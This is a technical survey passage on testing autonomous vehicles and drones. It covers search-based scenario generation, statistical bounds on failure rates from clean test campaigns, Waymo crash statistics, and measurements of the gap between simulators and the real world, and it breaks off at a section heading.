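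IEE's engineers examined a small random sample of four failures. They agreed that interactions had caused all four, had not known about any of them, and identified ways to fix them. The definition assumes that one feature is responsible for each requirement, so it would not apply to something like the limit on waiting taxis, which no single component can satisfy or violate. The systems are now outdated, but the comparison between scores doesn't depend much on their age.

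Camera inputs are harder to search, because an image has far too many pixels to vary them all. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017), Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia imagined one image classifier that is always right and another that is always wrong, and searched for situations in which the car is safe with the first but not with the second. The real classifier's mistakes matter only in those situations, so they looked there for images it gets wrong, then ran the whole system to see whether it violated its specification. The classifier's error rate alone could not have been used to identify which errors matter, because overlooking an obstacle may be harmless at 200 metres and fatal at 20. They demonstrated the method on an emergency braking system.

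### Interactions between vehicles

In 2023 Huai, Chen and colleagues presented DoppelTest in *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*. Every vehicle in the simulation runs the software under test, which was version 7.0 of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. They did this mainly to settle who is to blame for a collision. When a scripted car drives into the back of a driverless one, the driverless one has usually done nothing wrong, but when both run the same software, the software is at fault whichever car caused the crash.

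DoppelTest's genetic algorithm rewarded scenarios in which vehicles came close to each other, made many different decisions, had paths that crossed and broke rules. It also varied the number of vehicles and pedestrians and the timing of the traffic lights. In 240 hours it generated 165 scenarios with violations, and Huai and colleagues checked each by hand. They excluded 42 collisions in which a pedestrian had walked into a slow-moving vehicle that had the right of way. The other 123 violations revealed eight types of bug.

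For comparison, they also spent 240 hours on random scenarios with one Apollo vehicle among obstacles that moved at constant speed and ignored traffic rules. This produced 1,109 scenarios with collisions, about nine times DoppelTest's 123 violations, but the obstacles were at fault in all of them. In 1,097, an obstacle ran into the back of the Apollo vehicle. A large number of simulated crashes can therefore reveal no faults in the vehicle being tested. However, the baseline was easy to beat because it lacked both the guided search and the intelligent traffic, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

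One of the collisions involved three cars. Car A moved into the oncoming lane to pass car C, which had stopped. A then detected car B coming towards it and stopped across the centre line to give way. B registered A as a stationary obstacle and tried to go round it through the opposite lane, but stopped because C was there. Once B had stopped, A returned to its own lane and hit C, which had started driving at 10 metres per second. All three cars were running the same software, and each decision seems fairly natural on its own, except perhaps A's last one. A simulation with one Apollo car and scripted traffic would have produced this sequence only if somebody had scripted B's hesitation.

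Forty of the 123 violations can occur without a second car. Of these, 33 were failures to stop completely at a stop sign, five were red light violations, and in two the software failed to plan a route.

Cavaleri and colleagues' successor, EVITA, looks for interactions instead of violations. It counts an interaction whenever a vehicle changes its planned path and another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign probably caused the change. The search favours scenarios with many interactions and with interactions unlike those in earlier scenarios. It also favours scenarios with few vehicles because they are easier to debug. On Apollo, EVITA found 53 collisions and DoppelTest found 30. Classified by point of impact, relative speed and angle, EVITA's collisions were of 14 kinds and DoppelTest's were of 4. With another driving program, EVITA found more kinds of collision on each of five highway and suburban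 maps.

Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more diverse interactions lead to more diverse collisions. The Apollo results don't fit this very well, because DoppelTest produced about as many interactions there as EVITA, and slightly more varied ones. Several of the 14 kinds of collision may also have been the same bug at different speeds, since all the collisions had similar angles and came from failed overtaking. EVITA's tests used the same version of Apollo as DoppelTest's, so they indicate which search works better but provide little evidence about current driving software.

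Drones in a swarm continually adjust to one another, so a disturbance to one can spread to the rest. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes two programs that search for ways to cause collisions indirectly by feeding false satellite positions to a swarm. One program succeeded in 48.8% of cases on average. The other succeeded in 60.2% under one of two popular swarm control algorithms and 86.5% under the other. Both did better against larger swarms and when the false positions were further from the true ones. These figures measure how often an attacker with a simulator could find a weakness, not the risk in an ordinary flight. The higher success against larger swarms does suggest that a test of a small swarm is poor evidence about a large one.

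### Scenarios written by language models

All the searches so far adjust parameters that somebody chose in advance. Language models can also propose scenarios in words, and may use what they have learned about the world to suggest things that no engineer had made into a parameter. Hodge and colleagues have a procedure for this that runs on a laptop. They give a language model the system's requirements and descriptions of the system and its environment, and prompt it to write a scenario in a structured format. A second model criticises the draft, and the first revises it. The simulator then runs the scenario and measures how the system did. If the result looks like an edge case, the model writes similar scenarios. Otherwise, it writes a different kind of scenario.

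Hodge and colleagues report that the method found more edge cases and hazards than the baseline methods. They also see it as a complement to STPA, in which analysts can generate many scenarios but only a few are edge cases. Using the two together seems sensible. However, the second model is a weaker safeguard than it may appear, because two models trained on similar text could well miss the same hazard.

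Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang (2026) propose a similar loop for drones in *AutonomyLens*, which is so far a design without experiments. If a search-and-rescue drone loses sight of a missing person when a gust coincides with poor satellite reception, a language model would suggest a cause and write variants of the scenario with stronger gusts or earlier loss of reception. Agrawal and colleagues warn that the model may produce invented or overconfident explanations, so they want every explanation tied to particular moments in the trace and treat the model's output as a proposal for a developer to review. The variants provide a partial check, because running them in the simulator can show whether a proposed cause changes the outcome.

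### Why a search that finds nothing proves nothing

Searches usually stop because time runs out. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues stopped after 12 hours, partly because IEE's experts considered anything longer impractical. Random sampling would eventually find any failure that has a positive probability under the scenario distribution, but it may take centuries. Agrawal and colleagues list when to stop among the problems they have yet to solve.

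A search can stop finding new failures while many remain. In Ben Abdessalem and colleagues' experiment, all three searches levelled off after about ten hours. In the first version of the system, the search that rewarded only branch coverage had by then found an average of 0.4 failures, while the best search had found 5.9. An engineer who saw only the first search's results might have concluded that there was almost nothing left to find. In the drone study, a graph that identified promising pairs of drones made one search program more than ten times as successful, so the same swarms would have looked far safer without it.

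Even a perfect search can find only failures that the scenario format can express. The IEE scenarios contained one car ahead, one pedestrian and one traffic sign, so two pedestrians could never distract the system at the same time. DoppelTest gives each vehicle the exact positions of the others instead of what its sensors would have detected, which rules out any failure that begins with a sensor. Agrawal and colleagues point out that existing scenario languages suit road traffic, and that wind, poor satellite reception and mixtures of people, animals and machines are hard to express in them. Language models do not remove this limit, because a model might suggest a power cut across a whole district, but that is of little use if the simulator contains no remote operators.

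Finally, the harm may occur in the simulation without anyone noticing. The test oracle, the part of a test that decides whether a trace is acceptable, can be difficult to write even for familiar rules. In one DoppelTest scenario, a car braked for a yellow light, stopped on the stop line, and then completed its left turn on red because it no longer considered the signal. The written law did not settle every detail, so Huai and colleagues asked a police officer, who confirmed that a driver would get a ticket.

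Harms that the oracle does not check for are a worse problem, because the search cannot report them. DoppelTest checks for collisions, red light violations, incomplete stops at stop signs and failures to plan a route. If five cars all stand still at a junction, each waiting for another to go, DoppelTest records no failure. It would also have recorded none for the December stoppage in San Francisco. Adding the two-minute limit on waiting to the oracle would not help by itself, because each DoppelTest scenario lasts only 30 seconds.

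## What can be claimed when no failure is found

A search that finds no failure proves nothing by itself, but if engineers drew the scenarios at random, they can use the result to calculate an upper limit on the probability of failure.

### The limit after a clean campaign

Suppose engineers draw n scenarios independently from a scenario distribution, run each one and see no failure. Let p be the probability that a run drawn in this way fails. Each run is clean with probability 1 − p, so the whole campaign is clean with probability

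(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is large, a clean campaign would take a lot of luck. By convention, engineers reject every value of p for which that luck has a probability below 5%. The cut-off is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, and solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 10,000 fails, they need 29,956 clean runs. To claim less than one failure per billion hours, they need about 3 billion clean hours, which is 342,000 years.

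"95% confidence" means that if the system is worse than the limit, the campaign has at most a 5% chance of finding no failure. It is often misread as a 95% probability that p is below the limit. The test can also reject systems that meet the limit. If the true failure probability is half the limit, 29,956 runs have a 78% chance of producing at least one failure. For a system ten times better than required, the chance is about one in four.

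### When some runs fail

The Clopper–Pearson limit extends the calculation to campaigns with failures. For k failures in n runs, it is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. With k = 0, only (1 − p)ⁿ remains. A computer can solve the equation for other values of k.

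| Failures seen | Runs needed to claim that p is below 1/10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 |
| 1 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | about 63,000 |
| 5 | about 105,100 |
| 10 | about 169,600 |

Engineers have to choose n in advance. If they plan 29,956 runs, see a failure, extend the campaign to 47,400 and keep going until the results fit some row of the table, the true confidence is below 95%, because each extension gives the system another chance to pass by luck.

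Engineers usually repair the fault they have found, and the repaired system is a different system. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn that a bad repair can make the software worse by any amount. They think testing can give confidence in a repair only if the software then runs for a long time without a failure. A cautious engineer therefore restarts the count of failure-free running time after each repair.

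### Failure rates too low to test

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. At that limit, its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours. A single copy on test would run for more than a million years on average before it failed, and 10,000 copies tested together would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure. They add that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

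A requirement this strict can be reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

Testers tend to meet the frequent faults first, so the ones that remain are rare and later repairs improve reliability less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 as six bugs were removed. They fitted a curve on which each removal cuts the failure probability by a constant factor. By that curve, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini describe similar diminishing returns in a command and control system. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after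 the 130th it was 70 times.

Cheap computing has since made it easier to accumulate the required hours. A million simulated copies running at normal speed would accumulate 10 billion hours in about fourteen months. However, a run without failures only bounds how often the simulated system fails, and the simulator has errors of its own.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from what an assessor believed before the test. Let λ be the failure rate per hour, and describe the prior belief about λ by a gamma distribution with parameters a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, b becomes b + t₀, and averaging e^(−λt) over the updated belief gives

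P(no failure in the next t hours) = ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

One way to represent an assessor with no prior belief is to set a = 1 and b = 0. The probability that a system runs for another t hours without failure, after t₀ failure-free hours, is then t₀/(t₀ + t), so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has even odds of lasting another 1,000. When a = 1, a prior belief has the same effect as b extra hours of failure-free testing. To get even odds of a million more hours from a 1,000-hour test, the assessor has to start with a prior belief equivalent to 999,000 hours of failure-free testing, and the test supplies only 0.1% of the total.

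Such a belief is hard to justify from a developer's track record. If a development method has met its target in all n earlier projects, and the assessor started out ignorant, the expected probability that it will meet the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 11/12 after ten projects. The formula also assumes that the new product is similar to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

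*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, while acknowledging that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Miles on the road

The target for driverless cars is less extreme because they are compared with human drivers, who killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock used the zero-failure formula to calculate that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they match this rate. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require 96 observed deaths, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded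 that test driving before release could not show that the cars are safe enough as measured by deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as frequent, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate.

Strigini defended their argument in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. He thinks the conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is the distance driven without an accident. He notes that the calculation assumes the car and the way people use it stay the same.

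The required mileage is now achievable. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 and, at more than 4 million miles a week, would have passed 275 million about a week later. But it drove those miles after release, with paying passengers. The 275 million miles are also enough only if nobody has died. One fatal crash raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, by the Clopper–Pearson calculation. Waymo writes that it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it does not report deaths separately.

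Crashes with serious injuries are frequent enough to compare. Waymo reports 100% fewer of them than human drivers in each of three cities, but the evidence is much stronger in some cities than in others. The table shows how many human drivers would be expected to have over the same mileage, based on Waymo's estimate of the human rate in the same areas.

| City | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Seen | Chance of seeing none at the human rate |
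|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0 | below 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

In Los Angeles, the upper limit is 3/67.1, or about 0.045 serious crashes per million miles, less than a third of the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, the limit is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22, so the taxis there could still be worse than human drivers even though they have had no serious crashes. Across all cities, Waymo had about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference far too large to be luck.

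Waymo's figures come from the company itself, although a journal published an earlier comparison covering 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, on a small sample. The IIHS researchers had to judge which of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles a person would have reported, and they kept 22%. They also had to rely on mileage that Waymo provides voluntarily, and other companies provide none. Even so, both analyses found, using different methods, that Waymo's taxis crash much less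 often than people do on these roads.

The evidence is weaker for the software on the road today. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because each has too few on its own. A release has driven about 16 million miles after four weeks in service. If it had no serious crashes in that time, the upper limit on its rate would be 0.19 per million miles, barely below the human average of 0.21. Any stronger claim about the new release assumes that it is about as safe as the old ones.

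### Reaching a limit with fewer runs

Importance sampling makes failures more frequent in the simulation and then corrects the estimate for this. Engineers draw scenarios from a distribution q that favours dangerous conditions, and weight each failing run by p(x)/q(x), its true probability density divided by its density under q. The average weight over all runs, counting runs without a failure as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the true failure probability, provided that q can produce every failure.

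Suppose the drone from the previous section, with its four independent standard normal gusts, now hits a wall only if the gusts add up to at least 10. The probability is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and ordinary sampling needs about 350 million runs to estimate it with a standard error of 10%. If engineers instead shift the mean of each gust to 2.5, half of the runs hit the wall. Each failing run is then weighted by e^(12.5 − 2.5S), where S is the sum of its gusts, and about 570 runs give the same accuracy.

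But suppose a second wall stands on the other side, and the drone hits it if the gusts add up to −10 or less. This doubles the true probability of a collision. The distorted distribution practically never produces such gusts, so the 570 runs still give the old estimate, with the same reported error of 10%. Engineers therefore have to know where all the important failures are before they choose q, but in a composed system this is often what they are trying to find out.

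Multilevel splitting divides the path to a failure into levels of a robustness score, and it needs no distorted distribution. Suppose that one run in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on to the sixth level, which is the failure. Engineers start 1,000 runs and save the state of each run that reaches the first level. They start 1,000 new runs from these saved states, with fresh random disturbances, and repeat this at each level. Multiplying the six fractions gives an estimate near one in a million. Under ideal conditions, the estimate from these 6,000 partial runs has a relative standard error of about 23%. Ordinary sampling would need more than 18 million runs to match that.

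This works only if the score changes gradually before the failure. A queue of waiting taxis builds up gradually, so the levels are easy to define. If a software update stops every taxi in the same second, there are no intermediate levels. Engineers must also be able to save the simulator's state and restart it with different random events.

Conservative Bayesian inference uses evidence from outside the campaign, but asks the assessor for less than a full prior distribution. The assessor might state only a confidence θ that p is at most ε, based on a proof or on experience with an earlier version. The method then finds the least favourable prior distribution that fits this statement. To support a claim that p is at most p*, where p* is larger than ε, that prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p*. After n clean runs, the probability that the claim is true is at least

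θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p*)ⁿ]

Suppose that, before testing, an assessor is 90% confident that the probability of failure per run is at most 1/100,000. About 8,300 runs without failure then give 95% confidence that it is at most 1/10,000, compared with 29,956 runs without prior evidence. If the assessor starts with only 50% confidence, it takes about 32,700 runs, so weak prior evidence does not reduce the number of runs needed. The method is conservative about everything except the assessor's initial confidence, so the result has no good basis if the 90% has none.

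### Why combining parts weakens the limit

All these limits apply to the scenario distribution that the engineers used. Let B be the set of situations that this distribution never produces, such as a blackout across a whole district, and let ε now be the share of real operation that falls in B. Even if the distribution is otherwise perfect, the engineers can conclude only that

real failure probability ≤ (1 − ε) × limit + ε

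because without any runs in B they have to allow for the possibility that the system always fails there. If ε is one in a thousand, no number of clean runs can support a claim below one in a thousand. Usually nobody knows ε, because B contains the interactions that nobody thought of.

Testing components separately supports a weaker claim than testing the whole system. Suppose ten components each pass 29,956 clean runs, enough to claim with 95% confidence that each fails in at most one run in 10,000. Adding the ten limits gives a limit of one in 1,000 for the whole system, and adding the ten 5% risks of error leaves only 50% confidence in it. To claim one in 10,000 for the whole system with 95% confidence by this method, each component would need about 530,000 clean runs. Even then, the claim would cover only failures inside components, under the inputs the testers chose. Littlewood and Strigini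 raise a similar objection to calculating a system's reliability from that of its parts. Such a calculation relies on a model that usually comes from the design itself, so it leaves out whatever the designers overlooked.

Engineers often assume that components fail independently, and tests that find no failures can make this look true when it is false. Butler and Finelli imagine a system in which three separately written programs vote on each answer, and each program fails once in 10⁵ hours. If the failures are independent, two programs fail together at a rate of the order of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true rate of joint failures is 10⁻⁷ per hour, a thousand times higher, a 100-year test would most likely show none. They cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini's explanation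 is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Independence is even less plausible for a fleet of taxis, because taxis with the same software can all mishandle the same situation.

For this reason, vehicle-miles are not independent trials of a fleet-wide event. A million miles may contain one city-wide blackout, and for the question of whether the fleet can handle a blackout, that is one trial. If the fleet has come through N independent blackouts without a stoppage, the 95% limit on its chance of failing in the next one is

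1 − 0.05^(1/N)

If a fleet of autonomous taxis goes through N independent blackouts without a failure, we can claim with 95% confidence that its probability of failure per blackout is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/N). This limit is 95% for N = 1, which is too high to be useful, and 26% for N = 10. It takes 59 blackouts without a failure to get the limit below 5%. The same applies in simulation, where a run with 800 taxis is one trial of the fleet, not 800.

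Crash studies also leave out cases where a taxi blocks a fire engine without a collision. An opinion article in Streetsblog made this objection in November 2026, noting that the American road safety regulator had warned in July of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Waymo's low crash rate is therefore no evidence about the limit on waiting taxis.

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim about a deployed system can be no stronger than the weakest piece of evidence it depends on. By this rule, a million failure-free runs with one taxi do not make up for a lack of runs with a whole fleet.

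### Covering combinations

Engineers can also choose runs that together include every combination of t conditions at least once, where t is small. This is called t-way combination coverage. The earlier example of ten components with four modes each has over a million joint modes. It has 45 pairs of components and 16 combinations of modes for each pair, so two-way coverage requires 720 combinations. Each run contains 45 of them, and a program can usually fit all 720 into a few dozen runs. Three-way coverage requires 7,680 combinations and at least 64 runs.

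A test suite with t-way coverage includes every combination of values for any t variables, so it is guaranteed to include rare combinations that random sampling can miss. If a failure occurs whenever the camera is restarting while the radio is off, two-way coverage will trigger it, however unlikely the combination is in practice. Testers often use small values of t because many software faults need only two or three conditions at once.

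However, covering 100% of pairs puts no limit on the failure rate, because coverage is not a probability, and it guarantees nothing about larger combinations. Any five of the components have 1,024 joint modes, and 30 runs can cover at most 30 of them, or about 3%. The coverage figure also does not account for the order and timing of events unless engineers add them as further conditions. In a warehouse robot example, Singh and colleagues list untested combinations of delays among the risks that remain after the experiment. Speeds and distances vary continuously, so engineers have to divide them into a few bands, and the tests can miss a failure that occurs only at a particular value within a band.

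For a fleet, the largest gap in two-way coverage is that some failures occur only when hundreds of components are in the same condition. If each of 100 traffic lights can be working or dark, two-way coverage requires every pair of lights to be dark together in at least one run, but it does not require a run in which all 100 are dark. Likewise, it requires every pair of taxis to wait for a remote operator at the same time, which twenty operators can handle easily, but it does not require hundreds to wait at once.

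## Measuring the gap between simulator and world

Simulated runs without failures put an upper bound on how often the system fails in the simulator, but it may fail more often in the world. This difference between a system's behaviour in the simulator and in the world is called the sim-to-real gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways the gap misleads testers. A simulator that is more benign than reality gives false confidence, because real failures never appear in it. A simulator can also give false alarms, which lead engineers to work on failures that no real vehicle would have. False confidence is the greater danger for a safety claim, and it is harder to measure because testers have to recheck the runs in which nothing went wrong.

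### Where the gap arises

| Source | What the simulator may get wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Images, laser returns, noise | The simulated laser scanner returns fewer points than the real one |
| Vehicle dynamics | Grip, slopes, delays in steering and brakes | The simulated car turns more sharply |
| Timing and middleware (software that carries messages between programs) | When messages arrive, and whether they do | One message in five gets lost |
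| Other agents | How people and vehicles move and react | Simulated pedestrians never hesitate |
| Missing couplings | Influences through something the simulator leaves out | A crowd overloads the phone network that the taxis use |

Missing couplings are the hardest to check, because the simulator has no setting for them. A fleet simulator could represent every taxi, street and remote agent accurately, but without a power grid and a phone network it could not reproduce the December power cut at Waymo's own facilities or the loss of phone service on 4 July. Heat can be a missing coupling inside a single vehicle. On a hot day, an onboard computer may slow down to avoid overheating, which delays perception and planning together, but the same software never slows down for that reason in a cooled data centre.

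### Why separate checks do not add up

Engineers usually check a simulator one source of error at a time, for instance by comparing the camera model with recorded images and the brake model with measurements on a track. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs 18.75 metres to stop. The engineers accept any modelling error that changes this distance by less than 2 metres. The real camera detects an obstacle 0.1 seconds later than the simulated one, which adds 1.5 metres. Messages in the real car take 0.1 seconds longer, which adds another 1.5 metres. The real brakes manage only 5.5 m/s², which adds 1.7 metres. Each error passes its check, but together they make the real car stop 4.7 metres further on than the simulated one.

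Errors can also cancel, so improving one part of a simulator may make the whole less accurate. If the simulated camera is 0.1 seconds too slow and the simulated brakes are too strong, the stopping distance is wrong by only 0.2 metres. Correcting the camera alone raises the error to 1.7 metres.

The errors add in this example because it has only one braking manoeuvre. In ordinary driving, each movement changes what the camera sees next, so a small error can grow. Errors may also share a cause. Heavy rain, for example, blinds the laser scanner and makes the road slippery, so a simulator that samples the two effects independently will produce them together far too rarely. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists communication, calibration and power among the things that supposedly redundant components may share.

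Researchers rarely measure the whole chain from sensors to outcomes. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 report measurements from more than one of four categories: sensors and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. Even those 61 do not show that a particular discrepancy changed a test's verdict.

### Replaying simulated tests on a track

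The most direct way to measure the gap is to run the same test in simulation and in the real world. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, using a car that turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The car ran Apollo 3.5, an older release of the driving software that DoppelTest later tested. The researchers built a digital copy of part of a Californian test track, then varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. About 2% of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe.

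They replayed seven of the cases on the real track, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In one of the five, the car hit the dummy. The simulator was therefore good at choosing track tests, since a tester who picked cases blindly would probably have needed many more runs to see a collision. The evidence about false confidence is much weaker. With one unsafe run in 15, the true share could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence, even if we treat repeated runs of a case as independent. In that unsafe run, the car passed 1.94 metres from the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. One run of a clearly safe case also came within only 29 centimetres of the threshold.

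To show that fewer than 1% of such runs are unsafe, they would have needed 299 runs, all of them safe. At their rate of about 25 runs in half a day, that would take six full days, plus half a day for about eight people to set up the equipment. Showing that fewer than one in 10,000 are unsafe would take about 600 days.

Some of the differences came from the track equipment. For example, someone had to start the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. Fremont and colleagues therefore extracted the actual timings from four track runs and used them to simulate each run five more times. They compared the car's trajectories using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the largest deviation between two trajectories in space or time, in metres or seconds. The real trajectories were on average 5 to 11 units from the simulated ones. Simulations of the same run, which should have been identical, also differed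 from one another by 1 to 4 units.

Engineers could transfer a guarantee from the simulator to the road if the deviation between the two were small enough. For example, if they knew that real trajectories never stray more than half a metre from simulated ones, they could require an extra half metre of clearance in simulation. These deviations are too large for such a margin to be practical at a junction, and Fremont and colleagues agree that their simulator was not accurate enough for guarantees.

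### The same tests in two simulators

Comparing two simulators is cheaper, because nobody has to build a track or a car. *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) tested PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians, in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. Borg and colleagues kept the scene as simple as possible, with one car and one pedestrian on a straight road. In each simulator, they used a genetic algorithm to find 400 scenarios in which the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian. They counted a scenario as a violation if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. They then ran each set of 400 in the other simulator.

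| Simulator used for the search | Violations found | Still violations in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

Most of the disagreement came from movement rather than vision. Of the 151 PreScan violations that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. In 38 other scenarios, PeVi detected the pedestrian in PreScan but not in Pro-SiVIC, so a company that used only PreScan would have missed these failures. The only conclusion that held in both simulators was that PeVi fails when the car is travelling faster than about 72 km/h.

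The experiment also had a timing problem of the kind in the first table. PeVi ran too slowly to receive all the messages from Pro-SiVIC and lost 20% of them. Borg and colleagues repeated each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times, took the most frequent result, and found no effect of the losses on the results. Taking the most frequent result is reasonable for comparing simulators, but in a search for rare failures it would discard a failure that occurred in one repetition out of 20.

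The comparison included no real car, so it can't show which simulator is closer to reality. When two simulators disagree about a scenario, at least one of them is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because both may share the same mistake. Borg and colleagues recommend using several simulators, which seems right for detecting errors.

### A small car and its digital twin

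*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a 1:16-scale car on an 11-metre track with a simulated copy of both. Three kinds of neural network steered the car along its lane. The distributions of steering commands were statistically indistinguishable between the two environments, but the distributions of the car's position in the lane differed. The real car followed a less smooth path and corrected its steering more often. A tester who compared only the steering commands would have concluded that the simulator was accurate.

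They then corrupted the camera images with effects such as blur, fog and noise. They tested 285 combinations of network, effect and strength, driving one lap with each in both environments. The outcome was equally severe in 165 combinations, worse for the real car in 76 and worse for the simulated car in 44. When they altered the images to deceive the network, the simulated car did worse in 16 of 36 combinations and the real car in none. The gap therefore has no fixed direction, so engineers can't correct for it with a single safety factor.

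The simulated car completed 86 tests without leaving the road. Simulation gave false confidence in 25 of them (29%), because the real car left the road, and in 21 of these it failed to get back. Stocco and colleagues found that the network's uncertainty in simulation helped predict which successes to distrust. If they had repeated on the real car only the tests with the highest uncertainty, about half of the total, they would have caught 21 of the 25 failures and saved about 13 hours of physical testing.

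The 29% figure applies to corrupted images. With normal images, every network drove 50 laps without leaving the road. The figure may also overstate the simulator's own errors. Stocco and colleagues trained the simulated car's networks on simulated images and the real car's networks on real images, so some of the difference may come from the training.

In a later experiment with a similar small car, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared pure simulation, a real car with simulated sensor data, a real car with virtual objects blended into its real sensor data, and fully real runs. Using a real car made the movement more realistic but left the errors in perception, which changed the car's behaviour more than errors in movement did. The blended setup came closest to reality. Errors in movement could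 matter more than errors in perception for a full-size car at motorway speed, where tyres and brakes have more effect than they do on a toy-sized car indoors.

### Learned world models

Some robotics researchers now use a learned world model as the simulator, a neural network that predicts the next camera images from earlier images and the robot's actions. The policy, the program that chooses the actions, responds to the predicted images as if they were real. Nobody has to write the physics by hand, but the gap now depends on the training data. According to *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a world model used to evaluate policies should preserve their ranking, success rates and risk profile. Most measurements so far concern ranking and success rates.

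The best world models rank policies well. *RoboWorld* (2026) took eight policies that had been compared on real robots, compared them again inside a world model, and obtained nearly the same ranking. More trials improved the agreement. But in *Compression Forcing* (2026), one of the tested world models rated an early version of a policy above the fully trained version, even though the fully trained version did better on the real robot.

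Some world models are too optimistic about how often a policy succeeds. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they were in reality, though the comparison used only five real attempts per task and policy. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations between model and real scores on four tasks, but the model's scores were slightly higher. The paper argues that this bias does little harm when the aim is to find the better of two policies. That is fair, but the same bias gives false confidence in a safety claim. The 20 starting positions for each task also came from the model's training distribution, so the results are no evidence about unfamiliar situations, where many rare failures are likely to occur.

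A world model can correlate highly with a conventional simulator and still have large errors. In *BWM* (2026), the correlations for six world models range from 0.483 to 0.986, but a model that overstated every policy's success rate by ten percentage points would have a correlation of 1. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports the size of the errors. Its success rates for eight policies differ from those in a conventional simulator by 2.8 percentage points on average, compared with 8.3 for another world model. This is accurate enough to choose between policies that succeed 29% to 85% of the time, but 2.8 points is 280 times a failure probability of one in 10,000. That error also doesn't include the gap between the conventional simulator and reality.

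A better test for safety is whether the same disturbances cause failures in both the simulator and the real world. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) includes this among its measures, with separate success rates for changes in appearance, layout, instructions and behaviour.

### A bound on the real failure probability

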